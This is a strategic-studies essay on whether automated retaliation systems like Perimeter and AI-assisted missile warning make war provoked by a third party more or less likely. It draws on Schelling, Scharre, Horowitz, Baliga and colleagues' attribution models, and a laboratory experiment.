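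The best argument that automatic retaliation could make catalytic war harder to start is that it lets leaders wait. A third party that fakes the signs of an attack is counting on its victim to respond in a hurry. As described, Perimeter would have let Soviet leaders take their time, and a false radar signal could not have met its conditions. The third party would have needed a real nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, silence from the General Staff, and compliant officers in the bunker, all during a crisis tense enough that the leadership had switched the system on.

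One event could satisfy several of those conditions at once. Suppose a third party smuggled a nuclear bomb into Moscow during such a crisis, and the explosion destroyed both the leadership and the General Staff's communications. The sensors would correctly detect a nuclear explosion but could not identify where the bomb came from. The duty officers would have to decide whether to launch at the United States with very little information and nobody to ask. A system like Perimeter therefore makes simple deceptions less dangerous but may increase the danger from one that uses a real nuclear explosion. This scenario is an inference from the reported design, and it would be much harder for a third party to carry out than spoofing an air-defence battery.

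The calming effect also depends on the system waiting for an actual explosion before it retaliates. Kahn warned, in a passage Wohlstetter quotes, that a force that looks "trigger-happy" can frighten an enemy into striking first. A device that launches on warning would look trigger-happy, and it would take away the time for checking that made delegation attractive.

Other arrangements can also make it safe for leaders to wait. Schelling's earlier argument about forces that can survive a first strike applies to missile submarines that an enemy cannot find, provided that orders can still reach them. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022) suggests that long-endurance uncrewed vehicles might be harder to destroy and so reduce the fear of decapitation. Automatic launch is most tempting for a country that lacks such forces or does not trust its communications.

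### The rule has to be known

An automatic response can deter only those who know about it and believe it is real, and convincing them is hard. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can see that swerving is no longer possible. Military automation is in software, which the other side cannot see. A state that automates its response but cannot prove it gives up the ability to hold back and still fails to convince its adversaries.

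Proving that retaliation is automatic would normally mean letting the enemy inspect the system, and whatever convinces the enemy could also help a third party trying to trigger it. This problem is less severe for nuclear retaliation than it first appears, because a government only has to convince its enemy that a nuclear attack would bring a reply. It does not have to reveal which sensors it uses or how many explosions they must detect. Rules about smaller offences have to be more specific. If a battery fires at anything that crosses a certain line, neighbouring states need to know where the line is to avoid being fired on, and third parties will then know too.

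The two sides may interpret even a published rule differently. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russian and Western officials understand deterrence differently, with more weight on coercion, ambiguity and early escalation in Russian thinking. Systems built on one set of assumptions could misread signals based on the other. Zatsepina allows that AI might stabilize deterrence in theory, but only with transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, and countries that had all three would have much less need to deter each other.

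### The 2019 proposal and current positions

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published an essay titled *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, decide how to respond and give the order. They suggested an artificial intelligence system with responses chosen in advance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea the next month. He said he wanted AI almost everywhere in the Defense Department, but not in nuclear command and control.

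To save time, such a system has to act before the warheads land, so it depends on warning sensors. Perimeter reportedly waited for explosions, so the American proposal was closer to the trigger-happy force that Kahn feared and easier for a third party to fool. Horowitz and colleagues also point out that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers cannot use examples to train software to judge whether one is coming, and analysts writing rules for the software may not know which signs to look for.

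In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) thinks no government is likely to hand nuclear decisions over to AI. American law and a 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi both favour human control, and China reserves launch authority for the chairman of its Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Singer's main reason is that leaders have too much confidence in their own judgment to give up the most important decision of their lives.

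That argument is persuasive when applied to a computer, but Eisenhower had plenty of confidence in his own judgment and still delegated, because he feared there would be no time to use it. Singer also reports that hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten, which would create the same time pressure that led Eisenhower to delegate.

Russia's position is harder to establish. Johnson mentions media reports that Perimeter now uses AI, without endorsing them. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, invoked the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev used the system's reputation as a threat but revealed nothing about how it works.

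### Small attacks and attackers who want a reply

Air defences and artillery do not face the same credibility problem as nuclear weapons. An attacker can expect a warship to shoot at an incoming missile, because the crew's lives are at stake. Automation makes the defence faster and may deter an attacker who expects to fail, but it adds little to the defender's apparent resolve.

The commitment argument is stronger when applied to minor harassment. Schelling noticed that an aggressor who proceeds in "moderate bites" can expect the victim to let each one pass. A few shells across a border may never seem serious enough for the cabinet to discuss, and a government that considers each incident separately may end up tolerating all of them. Under a standing return-fire rule, every shell draws a response. That response is also small enough for the threat to be believable. Schelling describes a similar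 device for tanks on riot duty. Rioters may doubt that a crew would use its machine guns on them, but a mildly electrified bumper works automatically and does not threaten to kill anyone.

The case for deterrence assumes that the attacker wants to avoid retaliation. A state that shells its neighbour and gets shelled in return has a reason to stop. But an armed group that fires from someone else's territory may want return fire to land there, in which case certain retaliation encourages it to attack.

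## The case that machines reject false triggers more consistently than people

A third party that fakes an attack to start a war between two other countries fails if the defence recognizes the fake. People often miss fakes when tired or frightened, while a machine applies the same test at the end of a night shift as at the start. If machines are better at spotting fakes, automation could make such a war harder to start. It would not help if the third party fired a real rocket from someone else's territory, because a good sensor ought to detect that launch.

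### People under pressure

Leys names Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, as the main advocate of the view that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war more strictly than soldiers do. Several of the advantages listed in Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) would also help a defence reject false triggers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, even if that means taking a hit. It feels neither fear nor anger, and it can compare data from many sensors and intelligence sources faster than a person can. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe and ignore the rest. Arkin mentions this tendency as a likely factor when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

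Most of Arkin's evidence concerns the failings of people. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10 percent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians. This suggests that state of mind affects how people behave in war, but mistreating a civilian is a different failing from misreading a radar screen. Arkin presents better machine performance as a hypothesis, calls his laboratory's work very preliminary, and lists better software for telling combatants from civilians among the problems still to solve. He also deals mainly with how people fight wars, not with how wars begin. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, is more confident and writes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than soldiers, but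 he too is writing about conduct during a war.

Arkin's point about holding fire is weaker for air defence than for robots in general. An uncrewed patrol boat that waits to be hit may be lost, but a battery that guards a city cannot wait in the same way, because waiting would endanger the people it protects.

### Air defence and missile warning

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US working paper for United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, makes a related argument that troops under fire have little time to take precautions and that machines can give them more. Robots can scout ahead, so fewer soldiers have to shoot back at once to save themselves. A system called Boomerang uses microphones and a computer to locate the source of gunfire in less than a second. Automated guns that destroy incoming rockets and shells can leave time for "a considered response".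 The paper is about civilian casualties, but the last point also applies to provocation, since a base that has just shot down a shell can take the time to find out who fired it before responding.

In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the United States stated that less human involvement may sometimes be more appropriate. Its examples were Phalanx, a gun system that shoots down incoming missiles, the Aegis naval air-defence system and the Patriot. It reasoned that a machine can strike an incoming projectile faster and more accurately than a gunner can. But a machine that excels at hitting missiles could still be poor at telling a missile from an airliner. The United States also made a more relevant argument about judgment. It said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike exercises little judgment, and that automating the basic tasks could give that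 operator time to understand the wider situation. A fair comparison would therefore be between the machine and a real operator working in a hurry, rather than an ideal one.

The most direct claim for missile warning comes from American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, which suggests that AI could distinguish real attacks from false alarms, and that a human operator facing a false alarm is more likely to succumb to stress and bias. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, many experts who worry about AI in nuclear command also think it could provide "more consistent detection and tracking". In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) thinks AI in early-warning systems could help prevent escalation, but only if people understand the risks better.

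Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future*, has since set out both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He notes that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal mistakes, and that software that recognized a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. Militaries also have good reason to test such software strictly, because they want their systems to work. But engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and adversaries or third parties might be able to spoof it. Horowitz concludes that there is no empirical evidence yet to decide between the two sides.

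The Pentagon is nevertheless looking for software of this kind. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported in September on a request from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American military. The unit said existing tools have difficulty distinguishing closely spaced objects. It wanted software that would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence into one constantly updated account of space and missile threats. It asked for results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst for a decision, to a person supervising the system, or straight into an automated process.

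The request shows that the Pentagon expects software to help sort out confusing data and is willing to consider acting on the results automatically, but it isn't evidence that software does this better than people, because bidders only had to demonstrate better speed and accuracy than existing systems. Peck mentions no limit on false alarms and no test against deliberate deception.

In an earlier notice, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*, the unit did ask for sensors that could tell decoys from real missile threats. Decoys usually accompany a real attack, and the defender has to avoid wasting interceptors on them. A catalyst's fake has no attack behind it, and a sensor built to find the real missile in a group may not be good at recognizing when none of them is real.

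### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

If an attack is under way, a warning system either raises an alarm (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If there is no attack, it either raises a false alarm or correctly stays silent. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do.

Suppose a computer scores each track from 0 to 100 by how much it resembles a missile, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A threshold of 60 will flag nearly every missile, but also many business jets. Raising it to 90 will avoid most of the false alarms but miss some missiles. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and reducing both requires better information or a better way of scoring it.

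Evidence that a machine rejects more false triggers than a crew does means little unless the machine's hit rate is also known, because a battery that never fires rejects every false trigger.

The choice of threshold depends on which error a government fears more. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about false warnings of an attack, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real one, because they doubt that China's early-warning systems would detect a sudden strike on its nuclear forces. China is investing in AI partly to identify such a strike sooner. Two countries could buy the same software and set very different thresholds, and a third party could more easily provoke the one that set its threshold to avoid missing any attack.

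### Why most alarms can be false

The value of an alarm also depends on the base rate, meaning how common attacks are. In a hypothetical example, one track in 100,000 is hostile, and a system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises one false alarm for every 1,000 innocent tracks.

In an example with ten million tracks, 100 are hostile, and the system catches 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 are innocent, but about 10,000 of them, or one in 1,000, set off an alarm. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1 percent, are correct. In general, if *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of tracks that are hostile, the share of alarms that are correct is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

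Catching every attack would hardly change this result, because only 100 of 10,100 alarms, about 1 percent, would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 would raise that share to 9 percent. When attacks are very rare, the share of correct alarms depends mainly on how often the system mistakes innocent tracks for attacks.

Comparing many sensors helps most here. Suppose the system raises an alarm only if a second sensor agrees, and the second sensor is as good as the first but makes its mistakes independently. Together they would wrongly accept only one innocent track in a million. The same ten million tracks would then produce about ten false alarms and 98 hits, so 91 percent of alarms would be right. A person could apply the same rule, but probably not to thousands of tracks an hour. However, the improvement depends on the sensors' mistakes being independent. If a flock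 of birds confuses both sensors, the second adds little.

The base rate also changes during a crisis. If one track in 100 were hostile, 91 percent of the alarms from even the original single-sensor system would be correct. A crew that had learned to doubt the alarm in peacetime would have good reason to trust it more once fighting seemed likely. A catalyst who waits until then can benefit from that trust.

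### Consistency and accuracy

A system is consistent if it gives the same answer to the same data, and accurate if its answers are right. If an operator labels an ambiguous track hostile on Monday and an identical one harmless on Thursday, software that labels both hostile is more consistent than the operator. But if both tracks were airliners, the software made two errors and the operator made one.

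Consistency still has value when the answer is wrong. Engineers who discover that their software misidentifies a certain airliner as a bomber can permanently correct the rule in every battery, which they cannot do for human fatigue. But until someone finds the error, the software will repeat it each time the same data arrive. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes autonomous systems as "brittle" because they cannot set their instructions aside and use common sense.

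Software has no expectations, but its output can still reflect those of the people who supply its data. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to warn leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that fitted the leadership's belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war by striking first, and the program's assessments then strengthened that belief. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more inclined to trust its numbers. VRYAN dealt with long-term trends rather than radar tracks, but any warning system that uses human intelligence reports, as the Pentagon's new one would, could have the same problem.

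### A signal designed to pass

The figure of one false alarm per 1,000 innocent tracks comes from ordinary clutter such as birds, weather and airliners. A spoof designed to meet the response rule might succeed nine times in ten against the same system, and nobody could tell that from the measured rate.

Arguments from civilian safety have the same gap. In its 2024 submission, the United States pointed to a system that takes control of an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. This is good evidence that automation can carry out a pilot's intentions better than the pilot can in an emergency, but no one is trying to deceive the system about where the ground is. The reputations of autopilots and power-station controls likewise rest mostly on how they handle accidents rather than deliberate deception.

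Testing can narrow the gap if the testers include people who try to fool the system. But they can only try the tricks they think of, and a good result may encourage a crew to trust the system too much. The system's confidence scores may not help. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that data designed to deceive a neural network can make it give a wrong answer with high confidence. A spoof might therefore receive a higher score than a real missile that shows up poorly on radar.

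A convincing fake can fool an officer as well as a machine, so people are not necessarily better at rejecting false triggers. The strongest point in favour of machines is their ability to compare sensors. A transmitter that creates a false missile on a radar screen does not affect an infrared camera, which should show no heat where the radar shows a missile. A machine that checks both within a second forces a third party to fake two kinds of evidence at once. This works only if the designers have programmed the machine to treat the missing heat as evidence against an attack. If it ignores a sensor that detects nothing, the false radar signal alone will be enough to trigger a response.

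### When every machine makes the same mistake

Consistency can help a catalyst when several decision-makers have to agree. Suppose three officers must all accept a warning before a battery fires, and each wrongly accepts a certain kind of spoof 30 percent of the time. If they judge independently, all three will accept it 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If three identical machines receiving the same data replace the officers, any signal that fools one will fool the others. The second and third machines then add no protection, and if 30 percent of the catalyst's designs can fool one machine, 30 percent will fool all three.

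The difference grows if the catalyst can try again. A design that has fooled the machines once should fool them every time until somebody changes the software, but one that got past the three officers was probably lucky and still has only a 2.7 percent chance of doing so again.

Requiring agreement also makes the battery less likely to recognize a real attack. If each officer independently recognizes a real missile 90 percent of the time, all three will do so only 73 percent of the time, while three identical machines with the same ability would still all do so 90 percent of the time. The officers therefore get some of their protection against spoofs by missing more real missiles, as they would with a higher threshold.

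Scharre argues that people are "idiosyncratic", so thousands of them across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. A software flaw in one weapon, however, probably exists in every other weapon of that type. Even if each weapon is less likely to fail than one under human control, Scharre warns, many failing at once could do catastrophic damage. In a border crisis, a neighbour might believe that one battery had fired by mistake, but if ten fired within a minute, it would look as though someone had given an order. To cause this, a catalyst would have to get the false signal to all ten batteries, which is easier if they share a data network.

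One reply is that the machines need not be identical. An army could pair radars with infrared cameras and buy its classification software from several companies. Three systems with independent errors would let the spoof through 2.7 percent of the time, the same rate as the officers, but would decide in seconds. However, software from different companies might not have independent errors, because the companies might all train their missile-warning software on similar simulations, leaving it with similar blind spots. This objection is less serious for air defences, which have far more real data available for training.

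Another reply is that the three officers are rarely as independent as the calculation assumes. They have had the same training and usually look at the same display. Suppose a quarter of spoofs would convince anyone watching, and each officer independently accepts about 7 percent of the rest. Each officer still accepts 30 percent of spoofs overall, but all three are now fooled together 25 percent of the time, which is nearly as bad as the identical machines.

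The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which Scharre describes for a different purpose, shows how a shared source of information can mislead a whole team. A valve that should have let emergency cooling water through was closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have alerted the operators. A second valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. Several people were on duty and reacted quickly, but another person watching the same control panel would not have helped. Similarly, an extra officer in an air-defence crew helps little without a second source of information.

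## Whether a third party can exploit a known retaliation rule

Schelling wanted the enemy to know in advance that retaliation would follow an attack. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) treats laws and automated algorithms as two ways for a government to commit itself like this, and cites evidence from Schwartz and Horowitz that people perceive automated systems as commitments. But a third party can learn the rule as easily as the enemy can. Two models from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, help to show when this matters. Neither deals with automated weapons, so applying them here takes some inference.

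### A defender who is unsure who attacked

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a model, designed with cyberattacks in mind, of *n* potential attackers and one defender. With probability γ, one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to strike and decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal *s*, which has probability πᵢ(*s*) if attacker *i* struck and π₀(*s*) if nobody did. One possible signal means business as usual.

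Attacker *i* gains *xᵢ* by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses *K* in any attack. It gains *yᵢ* by retaliating against *i* if *i* is guilty, but gets *yᵢ* − 1, which is a loss, if *i* is innocent. *K* is large enough that the defender always prefers no attack to an attack followed by successful retaliation. Only attacker *i* knows *xᵢ*, and only the defender knows *yᵢ*.

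Let βᵢ(*s*) be the probability that *i* is guilty given the signal *s*, and let *rᵢ*(*s*) be the probability that the defender retaliates against *i* after that signal.

- The defender retaliates against *i* if *yᵢ* > 1 − βᵢ(*s*).
- Attacker *i* attacks if *xᵢ* > Σ [πᵢ(*s*) − π₀(*s*)] *rᵢ*(*s*), adding up over all the signals.

The defender retaliates when the benefit outweighs the risk of hitting an innocent party. The attacker weighs what it would gain by attacking against the added risk of retaliation, so a state that might suffer retaliation over a false alarm even if it does nothing has less to lose by attacking.

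The defender can raise a false alarm, miss a real attack or misidentify the attacker. Misidentification nearly had serious consequences in 1998, when the Pentagon found intruders in its computer networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

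### Hiding behind the usual suspect

The model's main result is that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. Suppose two states attack equally often and a signal does not distinguish between them. After an attack, each is 50 percent likely to be guilty. If the first state triples its attacks, it becomes 75 percent likely to be guilty and the second 25 percent. A defender that retaliates against any state at least 40 percent likely to be guilty would previously have hit the second state, but now leaves it alone. The second state can therefore attack more freely, even though its own weapons and aims have not changed.

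This does not lead to a runaway spiral, because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the others. If all of them doubled their attacks, none would become less suspect. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, that is, only one set of strategies that nobody would want to change alone.

They also consider which state an attacker would imitate if it could disguise its attacks. Other things equal, the attacker picks a state that is more aggressive, easier to imitate, or easier to detect and identify when it really does attack. The last trait matters because if a state's attacks usually leave clear traces, a signal pointing to that state is convincing and leaves little suspicion of anyone else. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony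 of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier hack of Sony Pictures.

### When better attribution backfires

In this model, reducing false alarms always improves deterrence, and so does detecting previously missed attacks, if the defender can tell who carried them out. But two other kinds of improvement can make attacks more common.

The first is detecting more attacks but identifying the attacker less accurately. In a numerical example, Iran retaliates only when it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and Israel uses 80 percent of its opportunities to attack while Saudi Arabia uses 50 percent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some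 attacks that look Israeli were always Saudi, so the additional Saudi attacks make Iran less sure about those too. Iran ends up never retaliating, and both states attack at every opportunity.

The second is a search for certainty. Suppose the United States sometimes retaliates when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, although this might be a false alarm. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that can be detected in a quarter of North Korean attacks. The United States now always retaliates when it finds the snippet. If it doesn't find the snippet, it has more reason to suspect a false alarm, and the probability of retaliation falls from two thirds to one third. North Korea responds by taking a third of its opportunities to attack, up from a quarter.

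### What to promise in advance

So far the defender has decided how to respond after seeing the signal. Baliga and colleagues also let the defender commit to a response beforehand, and mention pre-delegation to military commanders as one way to do this. Commitment reduces attacks by every potential attacker, which supports the deterrence view. But the best commitment does not always require more retaliation after every signal.

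Their example has one attacker and two warning signals. The ambiguous signal is as likely without an attack as with one, while the clear signal is three times as likely after an attack. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker always attacks when it can. With the best commitment, the defender retaliates three quarters of the time after the clear signal and never after the ambiguous one. This deters the attacker when the prize is small, which is half the time. (The paper gives the new probability of attack as 1/4, which seems to include the even chance that no opportunity arises. Given an opportunity, the stated payoffs imply 1/2.)

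Retaliating after the ambiguous signal does not deter attacks, because attacking does not make that signal more likely. Retaliating after it also becomes harder to justify as deterrence improves, because there are fewer real attacks and so a larger share of ambiguous signals are false alarms.

### An attacker who wants the retaliation

In this model, an attacker that poses as another state is trying to escape blame. It doesn't care what happens to the state it imitates and would be just as happy if the defender did nothing. A catalyst would count inaction as a failure, because it wants the defender to strike the framed party.

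In a 2018 Kellogg Insight article about the research, *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, Baliga says that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have "every reason to do a hack that looks like China did it". But the model has no term for that motive.

Adding one is simple. Suppose a catalyst gains 100 if the defender strikes the framed party. Staging the attack costs 5, and there is a 10 percent chance that investigators expose the catalyst, which then suffers a penalty of 200. These numbers are invented. The expected penalty is 20, so the total expected cost is 25. If the defender retaliates with probability *r*, the catalyst's expected profit is

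100*r* − 5 − 20 = 100*r* − 25,

and the plan is worthwhile only if *r* is above 25 percent. If the defender's leaders check carefully and would retaliate against the framed party only 10 percent of the time, the catalyst expects to lose 15 and stays at home. Against an automated rule that the same staged attack would trigger 60 percent of the time, it expects to gain 35.

The result depends on how likely exposure is and how much the catalyst would lose from it. If the chance of exposure rises to 30 percent, the break-even point rises to 65 percent, and the automated rule is no longer worth provoking. An armed group with nothing to lose from exposure has a break-even point of 5 percent and would provoke the careful leaders too. Automation changes the decision only for catalysts whose break-even point lies between the two retaliation rates.

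The example also assumes that both kinds of retaliation are worth the same to the catalyst, which may make the argument look stronger than it is. A cabinet that decides to retaliate may order a major attack, while an automated battery may fire a few shells. If the automated reply were worth only 30, a 60 percent chance of it would be worth 18, less than the cost of 25. A catalyst might then prefer to provoke the cabinet, unless it expected the shells to start a larger conflict.

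An ordinary attacker, unlike a catalyst, is deterred by a high probability of retaliation. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models an alliance that shares its deterrent. In the model, an attacker gains *B* if nobody retaliates and loses *C* if the alliance does, so it attacks only if the probability of retaliation is below *B* / (*B* + *C*). If *B* is 100 and *C* is 200, the threshold is 33 percent. The catalyst in the earlier example acts only if the probability is above 25 percent. No single probability deters both, because any probability high enough to deter the attacker is also high enough for the catalyst to act.

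The defender can deter both the attacker and the catalyst only by responding differently to real and staged attacks. Aambø distinguishes the chance of retaliating after a real attack from the chance of retaliating by mistake, and counts a response to another actor's attack as a mistake. The alliance's members vote on whether to retaliate. Suppose there are four members, and each recognizes a real attack 90 percent of the time and is fooled by a staged one 30 percent of the time. If one member decides alone, the catalyst has a 30 percent chance of success and stages the attack. If three of the four must agree, the alliance retaliates against 95 percent of real attacks and 8 percent of staged ones, which deters both.

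In Aambø's simulations of a four-member alliance, requiring a majority vote to retaliate usually worked best, and leaving the decision to one member worked worst. But the calculation treats the votes as independent, which Aambø concedes is highly unlikely because allies share intelligence. The model also fixes the rate of mistaken retaliation, whereas a third party trying to provoke retaliation would try to raise it.

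Some of the earlier results look different when a catalyst is considered. After the United States found the code snippet, it retaliated less often when the snippet was missing, which encouraged North Korea. But for a catalyst that could use North Korean servers and could not copy the snippet, the chance of success would fall from two thirds to one third, and the expected profit from about 42 to about 8. In the example with two warning signals, a catalyst that can produce only the ambiguous signal has nothing to gain under the best commitment, but one that can forge the clear signal is better off than before, because the probability of retaliation has risen from one half to three quarters.

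### A provocation that deceives nobody

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström claim that a third party may be able to start a conflict even if everyone knows who it is and what it wants. In their model, two leaders, A and B, each choose to be hostile or peaceful. The table gives a leader's payoff for each combination of choices.

| Leader's choice | Rival is hostile | Rival is peaceful |
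|---|---|---|
| Hostile | −*c* | μ − *c* |
| Peaceful | −*d* | 0 |

Here *c* is the leader's own cost of being hostile, which the rival does not know. The loss *d* comes from staying peaceful while the rival is hostile, and μ is the gain from being hostile to a peaceful rival. If the rival is hostile with probability *p*, hostility pays better than peace by

μ − *c* + (*d* − μ)*p*.

If *d* is larger than μ, this grows with *p*, so each side's hostility makes the other more hostile. Economists call such actions strategic complements. If μ is larger, a leader who expects hostility is more inclined to back down, and the actions are strategic substitutes.

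The third party is an extremist who knows A's cost of being hostile. It wants A to be hostile but would prefer B to stay peaceful, and it can only send a public message. With strategic complements, it sends an inflammatory message only when A would otherwise stay peaceful but would turn hostile out of fear of B. B infers from the message that A is about to turn hostile, and does the same unless its own costs are very high. A expects this and turns hostile too. With strategic substitutes, the message fails because anything that made B more hostile would make A back down.

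In the first case, the extremist does harm even by staying silent. B infers from the silence that A is not wavering. This rules out some of the leaders who would have stayed peaceful, so B becomes more suspicious. Every type of leader on both sides would be better off without the extremist, including those who agree with it.

The "message" can be an act of violence, and the result still holds if the sender loses something by carrying it out, as long as the loss is not too large. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 2008 terrorist attack in Mumbai, which raised tensions even though Indian officials distinguished clearly between Pakistan's civilian government, which they did not think was involved, and the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence service. Baliga and Sjöström add that provocateurs have more power when the other side cannot tell their actions from those of the country's leaders.

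### A laboratory test

Evdokimov and Garfagnini's *Third-party manipulation of conflict* (2017) tested the model on 200 students at a university in Mexico City. Two players each chose between actions labelled A and B, one hostile and one peaceful. If both were peaceful, each earned 95 points. A peaceful player facing a hostile one earned 10. A hostile player earned 95 points against a hostile opponent or 105 against a peaceful one, minus a private cost drawn at random between 0 and 95. With no third party, theory predicts that players will be hostile whenever their cost is 47.5 or less, which is half the time.

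Some groups had no third party in the first half of the session. Others had a provocateur, who earned most when the first player was hostile and the second peaceful, or a peacemaker, who earned most when both were peaceful. The third party saw the first player's cost and sent both players one of the two labels as a public message. Each half had 12 paid rounds, with new partners and roles each time.

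Without a third party, players were hostile 36.4 percent of the time. A peacemaker cut this to 18.5 percent, although the theory predicts that a peacemaker's messages will have no effect. With a provocateur, players were hostile 33.8 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without a third party.

The provocateurs did not follow the strategy in the model. About half of their messages were hostile, compared with a predicted 11 percent or so, and the messages had no clear relation to the first player's cost, so a player could learn nothing from them about the opponent. Players still reacted to them. Controlling for cost, players were hostile about 46 percent of the time after a hostile message and 23 percent after a peaceful one. Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the messages worked as focal points, Schelling's term for options that people settle on because they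 expect others to do the same. Players who had already spent half a session without a third party also reacted, but the gap was smaller, at 49 percent against 37 percent.

The provocateurs probably had no overall effect because their peaceful messages calmed players about as much as their hostile ones inflamed them. A real catalyst would have no reason to send peaceful messages, but people might learn to ignore someone who only sent hostile ones, which the experiment did not test. The players were also students earning about $14 each, so their choices are weak evidence about how governments under fire would behave. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that a public provocation can push both sides towards conflict, but it does not support the particular mechanism that Baliga and Sjöström proposed.

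### When one side's response is fixed in advance

In the 2012 model, a message works because it reveals something about A. A true catalyst, a third party that simply wants both sides to fight, will send the inflammatory message whatever A is like, so B learns nothing from it and has no reason to react. Baliga and Sjöström use the same reasoning to show that a pacifist who always calls for peace has no effect when actions are strategic complements. Applying it to a catalyst is an inference from their model.

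An automated response removes this limit. Suppose B has a system that turns hostile whenever a certain provocation occurs. The provocation no longer has to reveal anything, because B's response does not depend on B's beliefs. A knows that the system will respond, so *p* equals 1, and A does better by being hostile whenever *c* is below *d*.

The payoffs in the Mexico City experiment, where *d* is 85 and μ is 10, give an idea of the size of the effect. If both sides ignored the provocation, A would be hostile for costs up to 47.5, or 50 percent of the time. If B's hostility were certain, A would be hostile for costs up to 85, or 89 percent of the time. A provocation that triggered B's system would therefore turn an otherwise peaceful A hostile in about 39 percent of all cases.

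Baliga and Sjöström come close to this case when they consider domestic politics. In their basic model, the two leaders can always end up ignoring the extremist. But if B's gain in popularity from reacting to a provocation is larger than *d* − μ, then under some technical conditions that outcome disappears. An automated response is like an extreme version of this political pressure. In Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), Baliga argues that both sides have to ignore provocateurs to deprive them of their power. A government that has automated its response cannot ignore them while the system is on.

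With strategic substitutes, the same automated response instead makes A more likely to back down, as the deterrence view predicts, because A knows that B will be hostile. A catalyst could still get B to fire, but the result might be one attack and no war. Whether automation helps a catalyst therefore depends partly on whether the framed party tends to answer force with force, which neither model can determine for a particular pair of countries.

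### Where to commit and where to hold back

Both the 2020 model and the break-even example support a firm commitment to retaliate where the evidence clearly identifies the attacker, and restraint where it does not. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that governments should react very aggressively once the evidence meets a standard of proof, but might want to back off when the evidence is very noisy, because others could exploit a blanket policy. Baliga and colleagues criticize a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who used it, and the same is true of a launch site.

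One compromise is to automate only a mild response and use it in doubtful cases. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) offers some support for this in its discussion of mechanisms that would automatically disable a state's own weapons or AI systems if it broke a commitment. The larger the penalty, the more certain the state would want to be that an adversary could not manipulate the trigger. But in the 2020 model, a milder option can weaken deterrence, because a defender unsure who attacked may choose it when it would otherwise have responded more strongly. This may be an advantage against a catalyst, which gains less from provoking a weaker response.

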